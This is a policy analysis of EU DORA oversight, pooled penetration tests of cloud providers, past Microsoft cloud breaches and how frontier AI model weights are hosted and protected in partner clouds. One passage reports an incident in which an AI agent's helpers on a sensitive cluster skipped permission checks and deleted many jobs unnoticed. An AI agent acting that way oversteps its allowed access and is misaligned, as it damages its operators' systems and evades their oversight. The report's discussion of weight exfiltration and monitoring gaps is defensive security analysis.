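On 2 December 2026, officials met in Paris to discuss how the oversight was working, apparently at the conference that the EBA announced as *The first two years of DORA Oversight*. Business Quarter reports that they indicated specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework. The officials announced no designation and gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) likewise reports only that DORA "could eventually reach" such companies.

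Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list of 19. The rule on subcontractors makes their designation more likely than it would be if only direct contracts with banks counted. If a bank's fraud software sends every suspicious payment to a developer's model, the bank relies on that developer even if its only contract is with the software company. If large banks had enough arrangements like this for critical functions, the developer could meet three of the four criteria.

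It is less certain that a model would be hard to replace. A bank that uses a model to summarise documents can probably switch to a competitor's in a few weeks, but switching will be much harder for a bank that has spent a year adapting and checking a fraud system around one model. The authorities would need to know what banks use the models for, and a contract register may not show that in enough detail.

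A developer that wants oversight can apply for it without waiting for the yearly assessment. It might do so in the hope that a single overseer's examination would reassure hundreds of banks. If a developer had applied on the day of the conference, the authorities would have had to decide by early June 2027. The developer would have to pay oversight fees and, if based outside the EU, set up a European subsidiary within a year of designation.

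When a bank rents a model through a designated cloud, the Lead Overseer can already examine the cloud's part of that service, but it can't use the same powers on the independent developer that made the model. The framework also covers only services to financial firms, so it gives an overseer little basis for examining how a cloud protects a developer's model weights.

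## What tests, audits and breaches of shared providers have shown

By December 2026, almost two years after DORA began to apply, there was still very little public evidence of how pooled tests turn out. One software company has described a pooled test in progress, but no public results seem to have followed. Groups of banks have audited the large cloud providers together for years, but they keep their findings private. The most detailed evidence of cloud weaknesses comes from real break-ins and from flaws that outside researchers reported.

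### The Murex test

Murex sells software that banks use for trading and risk management, and also runs it as a hosted service. This service was the target of what seems to be the only pooled test that a participant has described publicly. On 23 April 2024, AFME and Murex held a workshop for more than 90 people from AFME's member firms. Jean Al Zreibi, who manages governance, risk and compliance for the hosted service, explained how Murex was conducting the test, which was then under way.

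AFME's summary omits the names of the banks and testers, how long the attack lasted, what the flags were and whether an authority oversaw the work. Murex did announce the result of an audit, in which the accounting firm KPMG examined the service's controls for July to December 2024 and noted no exceptions. A company has good reason to advertise a clean audit and to keep even a flattering attack report secret, so Murex's silence about the test is weak evidence of whether it went well or badly.

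The test shows that a provider and its customers could agree to start a pooled test before DORA applied. It is less useful as a precedent for testing a cloud. According to Murex's *MXSaaS*, every customer has a dedicated installation that shares no data or configuration with the others, and outside companies host these installations on public or private clouds. So testers who took over one bank's installation would not automatically have a route into another's. The shared target was probably Murex's staff and the tools they use to manage all the installations. AFME's summary does not suggest that the testers also attacked the underlying clouds.

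Separate installations could rule out a similar pool today, because they make it easier for testers to avoid harming customers outside DORA. Each bank might then have to test Murex separately.

The workshop's participants worried most about shallow tests. Competing banks may prefer a cursory exercise they are confident of getting through. Participants also doubted that one scenario could suit many banks and still test them in depth. One suggestion was that regulators look for common features in banks' individual tests and then bring those banks together. This is sensible because after several dozen tests the authorities should know which providers appear repeatedly in the attack paths. Participants weren't sure that regulators had the staff for it.

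Before the rules applied, they also hoped that pooling would spread the costs and let banks draw on the provider's expertise. AFME reports no figures from the Murex test to support either expectation.

### No public test of a large cloud

Roughly 80 banking groups had received notice of TLPTs by March 2026, but there is no public count of how many will include a cloud provider in their tests. There appears to be no public record of a pooled test of AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud under DORA, TIBER-EU or CBEST, the Bank of England's older testing programme.

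A pooled test could be under way in secret. If a pool's banks received their letters in March 2026, it could need until about May 2027 to finish, even without waiting for approvals. Outsiders might then learn only that the test took place.

Denmark's programme illustrates how little information about tests becomes public. Danish financial firms have run TIBER tests since January 2019. Under Danmarks Nationalbank's *TIBER-DK Implementation Document* (2025), the central bank's test team can't share a particular test's results even with the management of its own department. The tested firm decides what to tell those managers. The team may share anonymous findings from several tests, but only within closed groups of firms and authorities.

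At the March 2026 seminar that Eurofi summarised, an official said the Danish tests had improved resilience at technical, organisational and strategic levels, but gave no figures. The central bank calls the tests "snapshots of specific scenarios rather than comprehensive assessments".

Denmark has also found a way to test some shared providers without a pool. Under an order that Finans Danmark reproduces, the financial supervisor decides which companies operate shared financial infrastructure, and the central bank then designates those that must undergo a TLPT themselves. One such operator is BEC, which provides IT to several banks. Banks don't have to persuade a designated provider to be tested, and an authority still oversees the test. But the order covers operators of financial infrastructure, so it would be hard to extend to a general-purpose cloud whose customers are mostly shops, hospitals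 and software companies.

Germany relies on volunteers. Deutsche Bundesbank lets key service providers of banks and insurers take part in its TIBER programme.

Danish authorities have been more open about a different kind of joint exercise. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Strengthened preparedness for cyberattacks* (2026) describes a stress test with 11 companies, including large banks and shared IT providers such as BEC and Bankdata. In the scenario, manipulated data made it unclear who owned which securities, and trading had to stop. The participants first talked through their response, then rehearsed it in real time. They concluded that no company could manage such a disruption alone and started work on a joint playbook for the securities market.

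Nobody attacked a live system in this exercise, but it shows that competing banks and their shared suppliers can design a demanding scenario together and publish something useful afterwards. Those running a pooled test could likewise publish the participants, general scenario and planned improvements while keeping the attack paths secret.

### Audits by groups of banks

Pooled audits are much further along. In a talk that HashiCorp published, a speaker from the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse said that when the company told an American cloud provider it wanted a full audit, the idea was "not compatible with their culture". Deutsche Börse considered itself too small to audit a company like AWS or Microsoft alone. After workshops with the providers and the regulator, it formed an audit group with other German financial firms. Dutch, Italian and Spanish banks joined later, and the group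 grew to more than 40 institutions.

Members of the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG) agree on a scope and a method, and share the work and the cost. The group audited Google Cloud entirely remotely in 2020 because of the pandemic (Urbas, 2021, *Earning customer trust through a pandemic*). By January 2024, AWS had completed its fifth annual audit by the group.

The 2024 audit of AWS ran from February to December, with all fieldwork done on site at one location in Europe and one in North America. The auditors used the Cloud Controls Matrix, a standard list of security controls for clouds. They looked at selected services and at company-wide controls, including how AWS manages privileged users, detects incidents, preserves evidence and changes its systems. AWS published this scope and praise from the group's coordinators, but no findings. Its announcement that it "successfully completed"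 the audit doesn't show how many weaknesses the auditors found, though the participating banks presumably know.

Similar work has started in Britain, where WCIT (2025), a London guild of technology professionals, announced that it and the accounting firm Grant Thornton had completed a first pooled audit of a major cloud provider for British and international banks. Auditors can also use the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for clouds that host AI. These cover the separation of tenants, identity controls and logging.

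The history of the CCAG suggests that the providers' resistance to pooled tests may not last. They also resisted full audits, which some of them now advertise. However, the comparison is limited because a test could crash a hospital's virtual machines, whereas an auditor reading records could not.

### Inspecting a control and attacking it

In ten months, auditors can examine hundreds of controls and check whether staff followed a rule throughout the year, while testers try only a few routes of attack. An audit is therefore the better way for a bank to find out whether its provider replaces its keys on schedule.

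But auditors mostly check one control at a time, while an attacker looks for two small mistakes to combine. Auditors also can't easily tell whether a tired night-shift employee will notice a patient intruder. Deutsche Bundesbank's *Implementation of TIBER-DE* (2025) recommends following security standards, but warns that human weaknesses and errors in applying the standards can quickly undo the protection. It argues that usually only a real attack shows whether the measures work, and that a threat-led test is the controlled substitute. The Bundesbank runs such tests and so naturally favours them, but the breaches below support its argument.

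Audits are best done before threat-led tests. De Nederlandsche Bank and Deutsche Bundesbank's *TIBER Short Read* advises that an organisation needs a basic level of security before it can benefit from a TIBER test. An auditor would find a missing update in an afternoon, so there is no point in paying for a three-month test to find it.

### The stolen Microsoft signing key

Third parties caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). That figure includes failures of every kind, so it doesn't show which layer of a cloud an attacker would target. A detailed investigation of a single breach is more useful for that.

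The best available account of a breach at a shared cloud provider is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a US body of officials and private experts, interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft and its main competitors. In May and June 2023, a group that the board linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

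The intruders didn't need passwords because they had obtained a secret key that Microsoft's identity system used to sign tokens. The system issues a token when a user logs in, and the mail service checks the signature before accepting the token as proof of who the user is. With the key, the intruders could make their own tokens.

Two mistakes let the key open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. First, Microsoft left it active for too long. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but staff replaced keys of this type by hand, and the company stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. It had no alarm to warn anyone that an old key was still active. Second, the mail service accepted consumer passes for business mailboxes, although the key was meant only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had begun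 publishing its consumer and business keys through a common service without adequately updating the software that had to tell them apart.

A customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion on 15 June through an alert it had written to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The alert depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. British victims didn't have the enhanced logs, which made it harder for the UK's cyber security agency to check Microsoft's account of events.

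Nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how the intruders had got the key, although it had drawn up 46 hypotheses and assigned a team to each. It did know that the same group had been inside its corporate network between April and August 2021. The group had got in through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft thought the two intrusions were probably connected, but had no specific evidence of a link.

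The board called the 2023 intrusion preventable, partly because other cloud providers already had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google recorded most of the tokens it issued, so it could recognise one it hadn't issued. AWS gave each customer's users and roles their own keys, which limits the damage if one key is stolen.

### Who could have found it

A bank testing only its own account could not have found either mistake, because its testers can't sign passes without the provider's key. They could still have used a leg-up to enter a mailbox and check whether the bank had the right logs and whether anybody read them. The State Department's custom alert is a strong argument for such a test.

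An audit had the best chance of finding the old key. An auditor who asked for every active signing key and its creation date would have seen one from 2016, past its retirement date. The auditor could also have noticed that Microsoft had no alarm for old keys and too few logs to investigate a theft. The confusion between consumer and business keys would have been much harder to find in documents, which showed the two systems as separate.

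The usual audits might not have found the key, even though an audit could have. The board evidently thought the existing checks were not enough, because it wanted the US government to update FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services, and to add special reviews after serious incidents. It also recommended that the US cyber security agency verify every year which key and token protections each major cloud provider uses, and publish the answers, including any refusals. European banks would benefit from such a list too.

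A pooled test could probably have found the confusion between the keys if the testers had received the right leg-up. Microsoft could have given them a consumer signing key made for the test and asked them to reach a mailbox in a dummy company. The test would have shown whether the mail service accepted a pass forged with that key and whether Microsoft's defenders noticed. This is easy to propose with hindsight, but the scenario would have been plausible in 2022. The board reports that industry experts connect the same group with attacks on Google in 2009 and on the security company RSA in 2011, when it stole secret keys. That history would have given a competent threat intelligence company good reason to suggest a scenario with a stolen signing key.

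Without the leg-up, the testers would probably have failed. If the intruders took the key during the 2021 break-in, they had at least 21 months to learn how to use it, compared with 12 weeks for a minimum-length TLPT. If Microsoft couldn't find the route in nine months of looking, a test team's failure to find one is very weak evidence that none exists.

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed a second break-in involving the same part of the company. A group that the US government attributes to Russian foreign intelligence had reached corporate email, and Microsoft reported in March that the intruders had also got into source code and internal systems. To cover routes like this one and the one in 2021, at least one attack in a pool should start with the provider's own employees, preferably in a business it has recently bought.

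### A flaw that reached every tenant

In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, the identity service that Microsoft's business customers use to manage their accounts. He could act as an administrator in any other customer's tenant from his own test tenant. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* (2025) explains that an attacker could have created new identities, given them any permission and extended this access to Microsoft 365 and Azure. For the bank with a payment system on Azure, that would include permission to write to its payment database.

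As in 2023, the cause was that a service accepted a pass that looked genuine without properly checking where it came from. Microsoft's services use internal passes called Actor tokens to act on behalf of users. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Microsoft fixes Entra ID global admin impersonation flaw* (2025), an old interface accepted a token from the wrong tenant because it didn't properly check the token's origin.

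Mollema reported the flaw to Microsoft on 14 July. The Stack reports that Microsoft had a fix in place worldwide within three days and added further protections on 6 August. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241*, the official record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity of 10. An assessment added to the record in September lists a proof of concept but no attacks.

This case shows that a researcher can reach the provider's layers without a pooled test. Mollema needed no contract with a group of banks, no designated entity and no 60-week timetable. Practical 365 recounts that he came across the flaw while preparing conference talks. It had gone unnoticed throughout the Secure Future Initiative, the security programme that Microsoft announced in November 2023. Researchers in Microsoft's 2026 reward programme also found ways to get from one tenant to another. For purely technical flaws of this kind,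 paying independent researchers is probably better value than a TLPT.

But Mollema reported the flaw the day he found it, so, as with the reward programme, nobody learned how long Microsoft's defenders would have taken to notice an intruder. Testers in a pooled test could have continued the attack in dummy tenants until someone stopped them.

But they would first have had to find the flaw. Mollema specialises in this identity service and wrote widely used tools for examining it. A testing company's references don't guarantee that anyone on its team knows a provider's forgotten interfaces. A pool should insist on at least one specialist in the identity system it wants to attack.

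The table gives a rough judgement of what each method could have found, assuming competent people and a provider that cooperates.

| Weakness | Test of the bank's own account | Pooled test that includes the provider | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signing key from 2016 still worked | No | Only if testers reached the key or received it as a leg-up | Yes, from a list of active keys |
| Business mail accepted consumer keys | No | Probably, with a consumer key as a leg-up | Unlikely without a technical trial |
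| Microsoft didn't notice forged passes | No, though the bank could test its own alerts | Yes, if testers could forge one | Partly, by looking for missing alarms |
| An infected laptop joined the network after a takeover | No | Possibly, if a scenario began at the acquired company | The weak procedure, yes; the infected laptop, probably not |
| An old interface accepted passes from other tenants | No, though a researcher with a trial tenant did | Possibly, with a specialist on the team | Unlikely, though an audit might question why the interface still existed |

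These are also only the weaknesses that became public. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud providers don't always register a flaw when customers don't need to act on it. Microsoft did register the Entra ID flaw, even though only Microsoft could fix it. A bank that compares clouds by counting published flaws may therefore penalize the provider that is most open about them.

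## Where frontier model weights sit in partner clouds and who controls them

European supervisors can use registers to look up which clouds a bank relies on. No such register exists for the weights of the most capable AI models, so an outsider has to piece together their locations from product manuals, company filings and safety reports. These documents are fairly detailed for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and much less detailed for OpenAI, which makes GPT.

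Anthropic rents computers from AWS, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. The largest deals seem to be with Google, reportedly for up to a million of Google's own AI chips, and with Amazon, reportedly worth nearly $100 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). SpaceX charges $1.25 billion a month for two clusters of data centres under an agreement that runs until May 2029. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* also lists a $30 billion commitment to Microsoft's Azure cloud from November 2025.

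These contracts show where Anthropic can run its models, but not which sites hold a complete set of weights. A cluster needs the weights to train a model or answer customers' requests, but may not need them if it only prepares training data, and Anthropic doesn't publish which clusters do which of these jobs.

OpenAI trained its models on Azure for years, and in 2025 it announced large deals with Oracle, CoreWeave and AWS. Microsoft also sells GPT to its own cloud customers. When Microsoft added Claude in November 2025, it called Azure the only cloud to offer both.

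A cloud provider can sell access to a model without hosting its weights. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed Azure among the places it offered its best model. But in April, a customer pointed out on Microsoft's forum that Claude models bought through Azure still ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure (Sondre, 2026, *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*). On AWS's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, which sell access to many companies' models, Claude ran on the cloud provider's machines. Anthropic has since added a version that runs on Azure.

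| Service | Whose machines | Who runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude through Azure, "Hosted on Azure" | Microsoft's | Anthropic |
| Claude through Azure, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic's, possibly including rented ones | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS's, for newer customer workspaces | Anthropic |
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS's | AWS |
| Claude on Vertex AI | Google's | Probably Google |
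| GPT through Azure | Microsoft's | Microsoft |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Google's | Google |

The same Claude model may be on several clouds, and in several regions of each. A thief needs only one copy, so the weights are only as safe as the least protected one.

### When the developer rents the machines

Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes the Azure-hosted version of Claude as a service that Anthropic itself operates on Microsoft's infrastructure. This version includes only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. Customers who want the stronger Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 apparently must use the version Anthropic hosts.

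Anthropic does put its best weights on other companies' clouds. Fable 5.2 is also available on a separate service, which, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, runs its models on AWS infrastructure for all workspaces created since 18 September 2026.

**Keys and logins.** Anthropic doesn't say who holds the encryption keys for its weights. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS can use their own keys, but these protect the content of their workspaces, not the weights. The most natural arrangement would be for Anthropic to create keys in the cloud provider's key service and decide which of its own systems may use them. The provider would still run the key service, and the chips would still need the decrypted weights to answer a request. Anthropic's engineers can log in to the systems that serve the model. It isn't public whether the provider's technicians can get into the machines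 those systems run on.

Anthropic monitors its systems, and the cloud provider monitors the layers below. Anthropic's February report lists ten notable controls that protect weights. For example, a second employee must approve access, and only approved Anthropic devices can log in to systems that contain weights. These two controls would do little against an intruder who got in through the cloud provider's administrators.

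At least three of the ten seem to depend on the cloud to enforce them. Anthropic uses the cloud's policy system to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. It also makes privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour and rejects sensitive operations from unapproved networks. An intruder with enough control over the cloud's control plane might be able to change those rules or work at a level below where they apply.

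**Noticing a copy.** Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive environments. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second. The slower rate gives defenders a reasonable chance to notice. But the limit helps only if the copy passes through it. If somebody read the weights from a disk or a server's memory below Anthropic's systems, probably only the cloud provider could notice.

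Anthropic's own monitoring also has gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, describes an employee giving an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was monitoring neither the employee's AI use nor the agent's helpers. One helper deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. Copying a file would be much harder to notice that way. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the helpers from skipping permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters.

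Like a bank, Anthropic can authorise a test attack on its own cloud accounts but can't extend it to the provider's control plane. Being one of the largest cloud customers gives it leverage with providers, but it had more before it signed its current contracts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to billions in spending while its own customers can leave at any time.

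Audits won't necessarily cover this arrangement either. AWS excludes Claude Platform on AWS from its standard certifications and audit reports because Anthropic provides the service, so a bank that relies on pooled audits of AWS has to ask Anthropic separately about the part Anthropic runs.

### When the cloud runs the model

Developers hand their models over to AWS to offer them on Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* describes "model deployment accounts", one for each developer in every region where Bedrock is available. AWS's Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the developers cannot access them. If AWS offered a developer's model in ten regions, ten such accounts could hold it.

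In an older description, quoted on AWS's forum in *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, developers first uploaded their models to an escrow account, which couldn't send anything to Bedrock's own accounts. If AWS still uses escrow accounts, they are one more place to protect.

Information about who holds the encryption keys is again only partly public. Poolside, another AI developer that offers models on Bedrock, states in its documentation that its models are encrypted while stored in the deployment account. AWS has to load a model to run it, so AWS's systems must be able to use the key, whoever formally controls it.

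AWS says Bedrock follows a "zero operator access" model to secure data (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*). The document is about customers' inputs and outputs, so this isn't clearly a promise that no AWS employee can reach the weights. Keeping operators away from the prompts on a machine would probably also make it harder to copy the model on that machine, but a developer should still want a written promise that covers the weights.

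The developer can see almost nothing of what happens in a Bedrock deployment account. It can't log in, and Bedrock doesn't currently share customers' content with developers, according to AWS's *Data retention*. That protects a bank that sends confidential documents to a model, but the developer would depend on AWS to notice if a copy of the weights left the account. It might learn of the theft only when AWS reported it or the stolen model turned up.

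For the same reason, only AWS can authorise a test of these accounts. The developer's contract may give it a right to request one, but those contracts aren't public. A bank that uses Claude on Bedrock has even less influence over testing.

One advantage of this arrangement is that somebody who steals an Anthropic engineer's password can't use it to enter AWS's deployment accounts. The developer exchanges the risk from its own staff for that from AWS's, and AWS has far more experience running locked-down systems. Whether that is a good exchange depends on controls the developer can't inspect by itself.

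The most closed example is Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work. In February, Anthropic listed it on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance. Anthropic said it didn't monitor how they used the model. It didn't explain who operates the model there or who guards the weights.

### When the cloud owner is the developer

Google trains its Gemini models and runs them on its own cloud. It therefore controls the keys, decides who can log in and watches for intruders at every layer. Without asking another company, it could order a covert test attack that started with phishing an engineer and ended in the control plane, though it would still have to protect its other tenants from damage. Google hasn't publicly disclosed how strictly it separates Gemini's weights from the systems that serve ordinary cloud customers.

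When Google hosts its own models, no second company has a reason to check its security. When Anthropic rents machines from Microsoft, each can question the other's security and has a reason to, because neither wants to be at fault for a theft. Outsiders have to rely on Google's own account of how well it tests itself.

Most of Anthropic's hosts also compete with it. Google has Gemini, Amazon and Microsoft train their own models, and xAI, the developer of Grok, built the Colossus clusters that SpaceX rents out. Some hosts are also investors. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Eido-askayo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 2026 funding round included $15 billion that large cloud providers had already committed. A host that owns part of Anthropic would lose money if somebody stole Claude, but it might also learn a lot from seeing the weights. Anthropic therefore has good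 reason to want protection that doesn't depend on the host's goodwill.

### Chips that hide weights from the cloud operator

Confidential computing is meant to provide that protection. Special features in the hardware keep a program and its data hidden from whoever runs the machine. Nvidia has offered this on its AI chips since the H100 generation, in combination with processors from Intel or AMD. Protecting weights this way takes four steps:

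1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the cloud.
2. The server starts a protected virtual machine, and the hardware records exactly which software it loaded.
3. The processor and the AI chip sign that record with secret keys built in by the manufacturers. This is called attestation.
4. A key service checks the signatures and the software. If everything matches, it releases the key, and the protected machine decrypts the weights.

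An administrator who controls the cloud's virtualisation software can then stop or delete the machine, but shouldn't be able to read its memory. For a developer that rents machines, this would mean that a stolen administrator's account at the cloud was no longer enough to copy the weights.

How well the technique protects the weights depends on who runs the key service in step 4. If the developer runs it on its own premises, the cloud operator can't approve a different program that writes the weights to a disk. If the cloud operator runs it, an intruder in the control plane might be able to approve such a program. AWS operates everything on Bedrock, so the technique could protect the weights there from individual AWS employees but would do little to protect them from AWS as a company.

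A flaw in the software that serves the model can still expose the weights, because that software runs inside the protected machine. An employee of the developer who is allowed to approve new software can also expose them. The operator can still see when the machine is busy and how much data it sends, and the developer has to trust the chip makers.

Physical access is the hardest problem. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a home-made device placed between a server's processor and its memory. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected machines and showed that this could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's chips. An attacker would have to tamper with a server inside the data centre, which is difficult for an outsider but much easier for someone who works there.

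There seems to be no public confirmation that Anthropic or OpenAI protects its frontier weights in production this way. Anthropic helped to publish a design for confidential AI services in 2025, but that design isn't among the ten controls in the company's February report. Claude runs on Nvidia's recent GB300 chips in Azure, according to a customer quoted in Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, but that doesn't mean anybody has switched the protection on. Much of Anthropic's computing also runs on Google and Amazon chips, which would need equivalent protection.

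Google has gone further in one setting, customers' own data centres, where it began to offer Gemini in 2025 on Nvidia chips with confidential computing. The need for protection is more obvious there because the weights leave Google's buildings.

### What developers say about their clouds

Anthropic has made the most detailed public commitments about weights, and people have argued about whether they extend to its cloud partners. In May 2025 it introduced its "ASL-3" protections, a stronger set of safeguards for more dangerous models (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025)). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which set the rules for these protections, also covered partners' environments, requiring the company to document how its models would meet the standard there even if the safeguards differed.

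In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka argued that Anthropic couldn't be keeping this promise. The policy was supposed to protect weights from corporate espionage. Yet a team at Google or Amazon with support from its executives could probably extract Claude's weights without much difficulty by going to a server and manipulating the hardware, though at great risk to the company's business and reputation. Habryka thought the problem worsened when Anthropic agreed to put Claude in Microsoft's data centres.

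Someone replying for Anthropic said the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, without exception, but that they couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka then asked whether Anthropic was confident that none of its hosts could extract the weights, even if an executive backed the attempt.

Much of the dispute was about who counts as an insider. The policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process weights. Habryka took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff and contractors, so a cloud executive would be an attacker the policy had to stop. Another contributor, apparently from Anthropic, thought it covered partners' employees who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. That person admitted not knowing every detail of how the company had vetted its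 partners' controls.

Habryka had no evidence that a host had ever tried to take the weights, and Anthropic's reply gave outsiders no way to check its claim. An intruder who took over the right administrator's account could have some of the same access as an Amazon executive, and a test can find out how much. The test wouldn't have to settle whether an executive would steal the weights from a company in which Amazon has invested billions.

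The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is less specific. In its main text, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections but doesn't mention cloud providers. A responsible officer must review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. That review would be a sensible time to insist on a right to test. Anthropic may also redact parts of its risk reports to honour contracts with third parties, so a cloud provider could have security duties that the public never sees.

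In the policy, Anthropic recommends that all developers of models that can automate AI research defend their weights against the strongest plausible attackers that don't belong to a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies in the regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats. If Google, which hosts Anthropic's models and competes with it, joined the regime, Anthropic wouldn't have to plan for an attack by Google itself, though it would still have to plan for intruders at Google.

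Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is probably the plainest acknowledgement that cloud partners affect the security of model weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect, partly because it keeps adding computers at providers whose security varies in maturity. Anthropic didn't name the weaker providers. It also redacted caveats on six of its ten controls without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether any control is weaker in a partner's cloud.

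After AI agents caused cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic introduced security requirements for outside organisations that run its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards. It could publish at least an outline of similar requirements for the clouds that hold its weights.

In 2024 OpenAI called for weights to stay encrypted until they reach the AI chip, better separation between tenants, and stronger physical security in data centres. These were proposals for the industry, and they don't show which measures OpenAI's own cloud providers have adopted.

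### What a developer can test alone

The table assumes the developer has no special agreement with the cloud provider. "Yes" means the developer needs no other company's consent, though a careful developer would still limit the damage a test could do.

| Layer | Developer rents machines (Claude on Azure) | Cloud runs the model (Claude on Bedrock) | Cloud owner is the developer (Gemini on Google Cloud) |
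|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff, laptops and offices | Yes | Yes, but the attack has to stop where AWS takes over | Yes |
| Software that serves the model | Yes, within the cloud's rules | Only on the developer's own copy | Yes |
| Cloud storage and key services | Only the developer's own settings | No | Yes |
| Control plane | No, beyond a first proof of a flaw | No | Yes |
| Software separating tenants | Only limited attempts from trial accounts | No | Yes |
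| Buildings and hardware | No | No | Yes, where Google owns the building |

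## Designing a pooled test for models held in partner clouds

No law requires AI developers to run test attacks on their partner clouds, and DORA's rules on pooled tests apply only to financial firms. A pooled test for AI would therefore have to be voluntary. The design below adapts the bank procedure. It is a suggestion, except for the details credited to DORA or to a published proposal.

### What exists and what others have proposed

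The closest thing to an existing commitment is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign it promise frequent red-teaming "as appropriate", but it doesn't specify how deep the testing must go.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose more detailed rules in *AI Security Priorities*. They consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked specifications for top-tier red teams second among security projects for cost-effectiveness. The specifications would state the testers' skills, budget and permissions. They would also set repair deadlines, such as two weeks for urgent weaknesses, and require the testers to try again afterwards. Without such rules, the paper warns, companies can underfund a test, forbid the useful attacks and still claim to have complied. Three of its authors work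 for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from these recommendations. The warning is still plausible, since cloud providers asked for similar restrictions on bank tests.

Under other proposals, governments would test developers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes a US regime with compulsory security standards and independent government penetration tests, which would need an act of Congress. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government fund periodic red-team exercises at frontier AI companies. The exercises could become compulsory by the third year for developers that have large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure. The proposal is mainly about secret tampering with a model, but testers who could tamper with the weights could often copy them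 too.

These proposals are mainly about testing the AI companies themselves. A developer tested alone still couldn't authorise an attack on its host's control plane.

| Element | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pooled tests of a shared technology provider | EU law, for financial firms only |
| Red-teaming by AI developers | Voluntary commitment in the EU code |
| Detailed rules for elite red teams | Proposed by Gekker and colleagues |
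| Government-run tests of AI developers | Proposed by Gekker and colleagues, Mitch and colleagues and *AI Integrity* |
| Several developers jointly testing one cloud | The design worked out below |

### Developers in the place of banks

| In a bank's pooled test | In an AI test | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Several banks | Several AI developers | Fairly well, but there are far fewer of them |
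| Shared cloud provider | The same provider | Well, unless it also sells its own models |
| Payment system | Model weights | Partly: a stolen copy can't be recalled |
| Designated bank, which directs the test | One of the developers | Badly: it would see its rivals' weaknesses |
| TLPT authority | No equivalent | Somebody has to take on the role |
| Hospitals and shops on the same cloud | The same customers | Well |

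All the developers want to prevent the same thing, so they can use the same kind of flag and the same scenarios. This part of the design is easier than in finance, where five banks may bring five different payment systems.

The small number of developers makes confidentiality harder. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models, compared with roughly 80 banking groups facing TLPTs. If three developers pool a test and an anonymized report shows that the testers stole files from two of them, the developer whose file was safe will know that both its rivals failed.

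Rivalry between the developer and the host is a bigger obstacle. Most of Anthropic's hosts sell competing models, so a report on weaknesses in Claude's defences would go partly to a competitor. The host has a similar worry, because a developer owned by a rival cloud company could join the pool and learn how to break into the host's systems.

Weight theft is also permanent because a developer can't get every copy back, whereas a bank can often reverse a false payment or restore a damaged database. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counted one or perhaps two leading models whose weights had permanently leaked, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. A threat intelligence company would therefore have to base its scenarios on thefts of other things, such as the Microsoft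 signing key.

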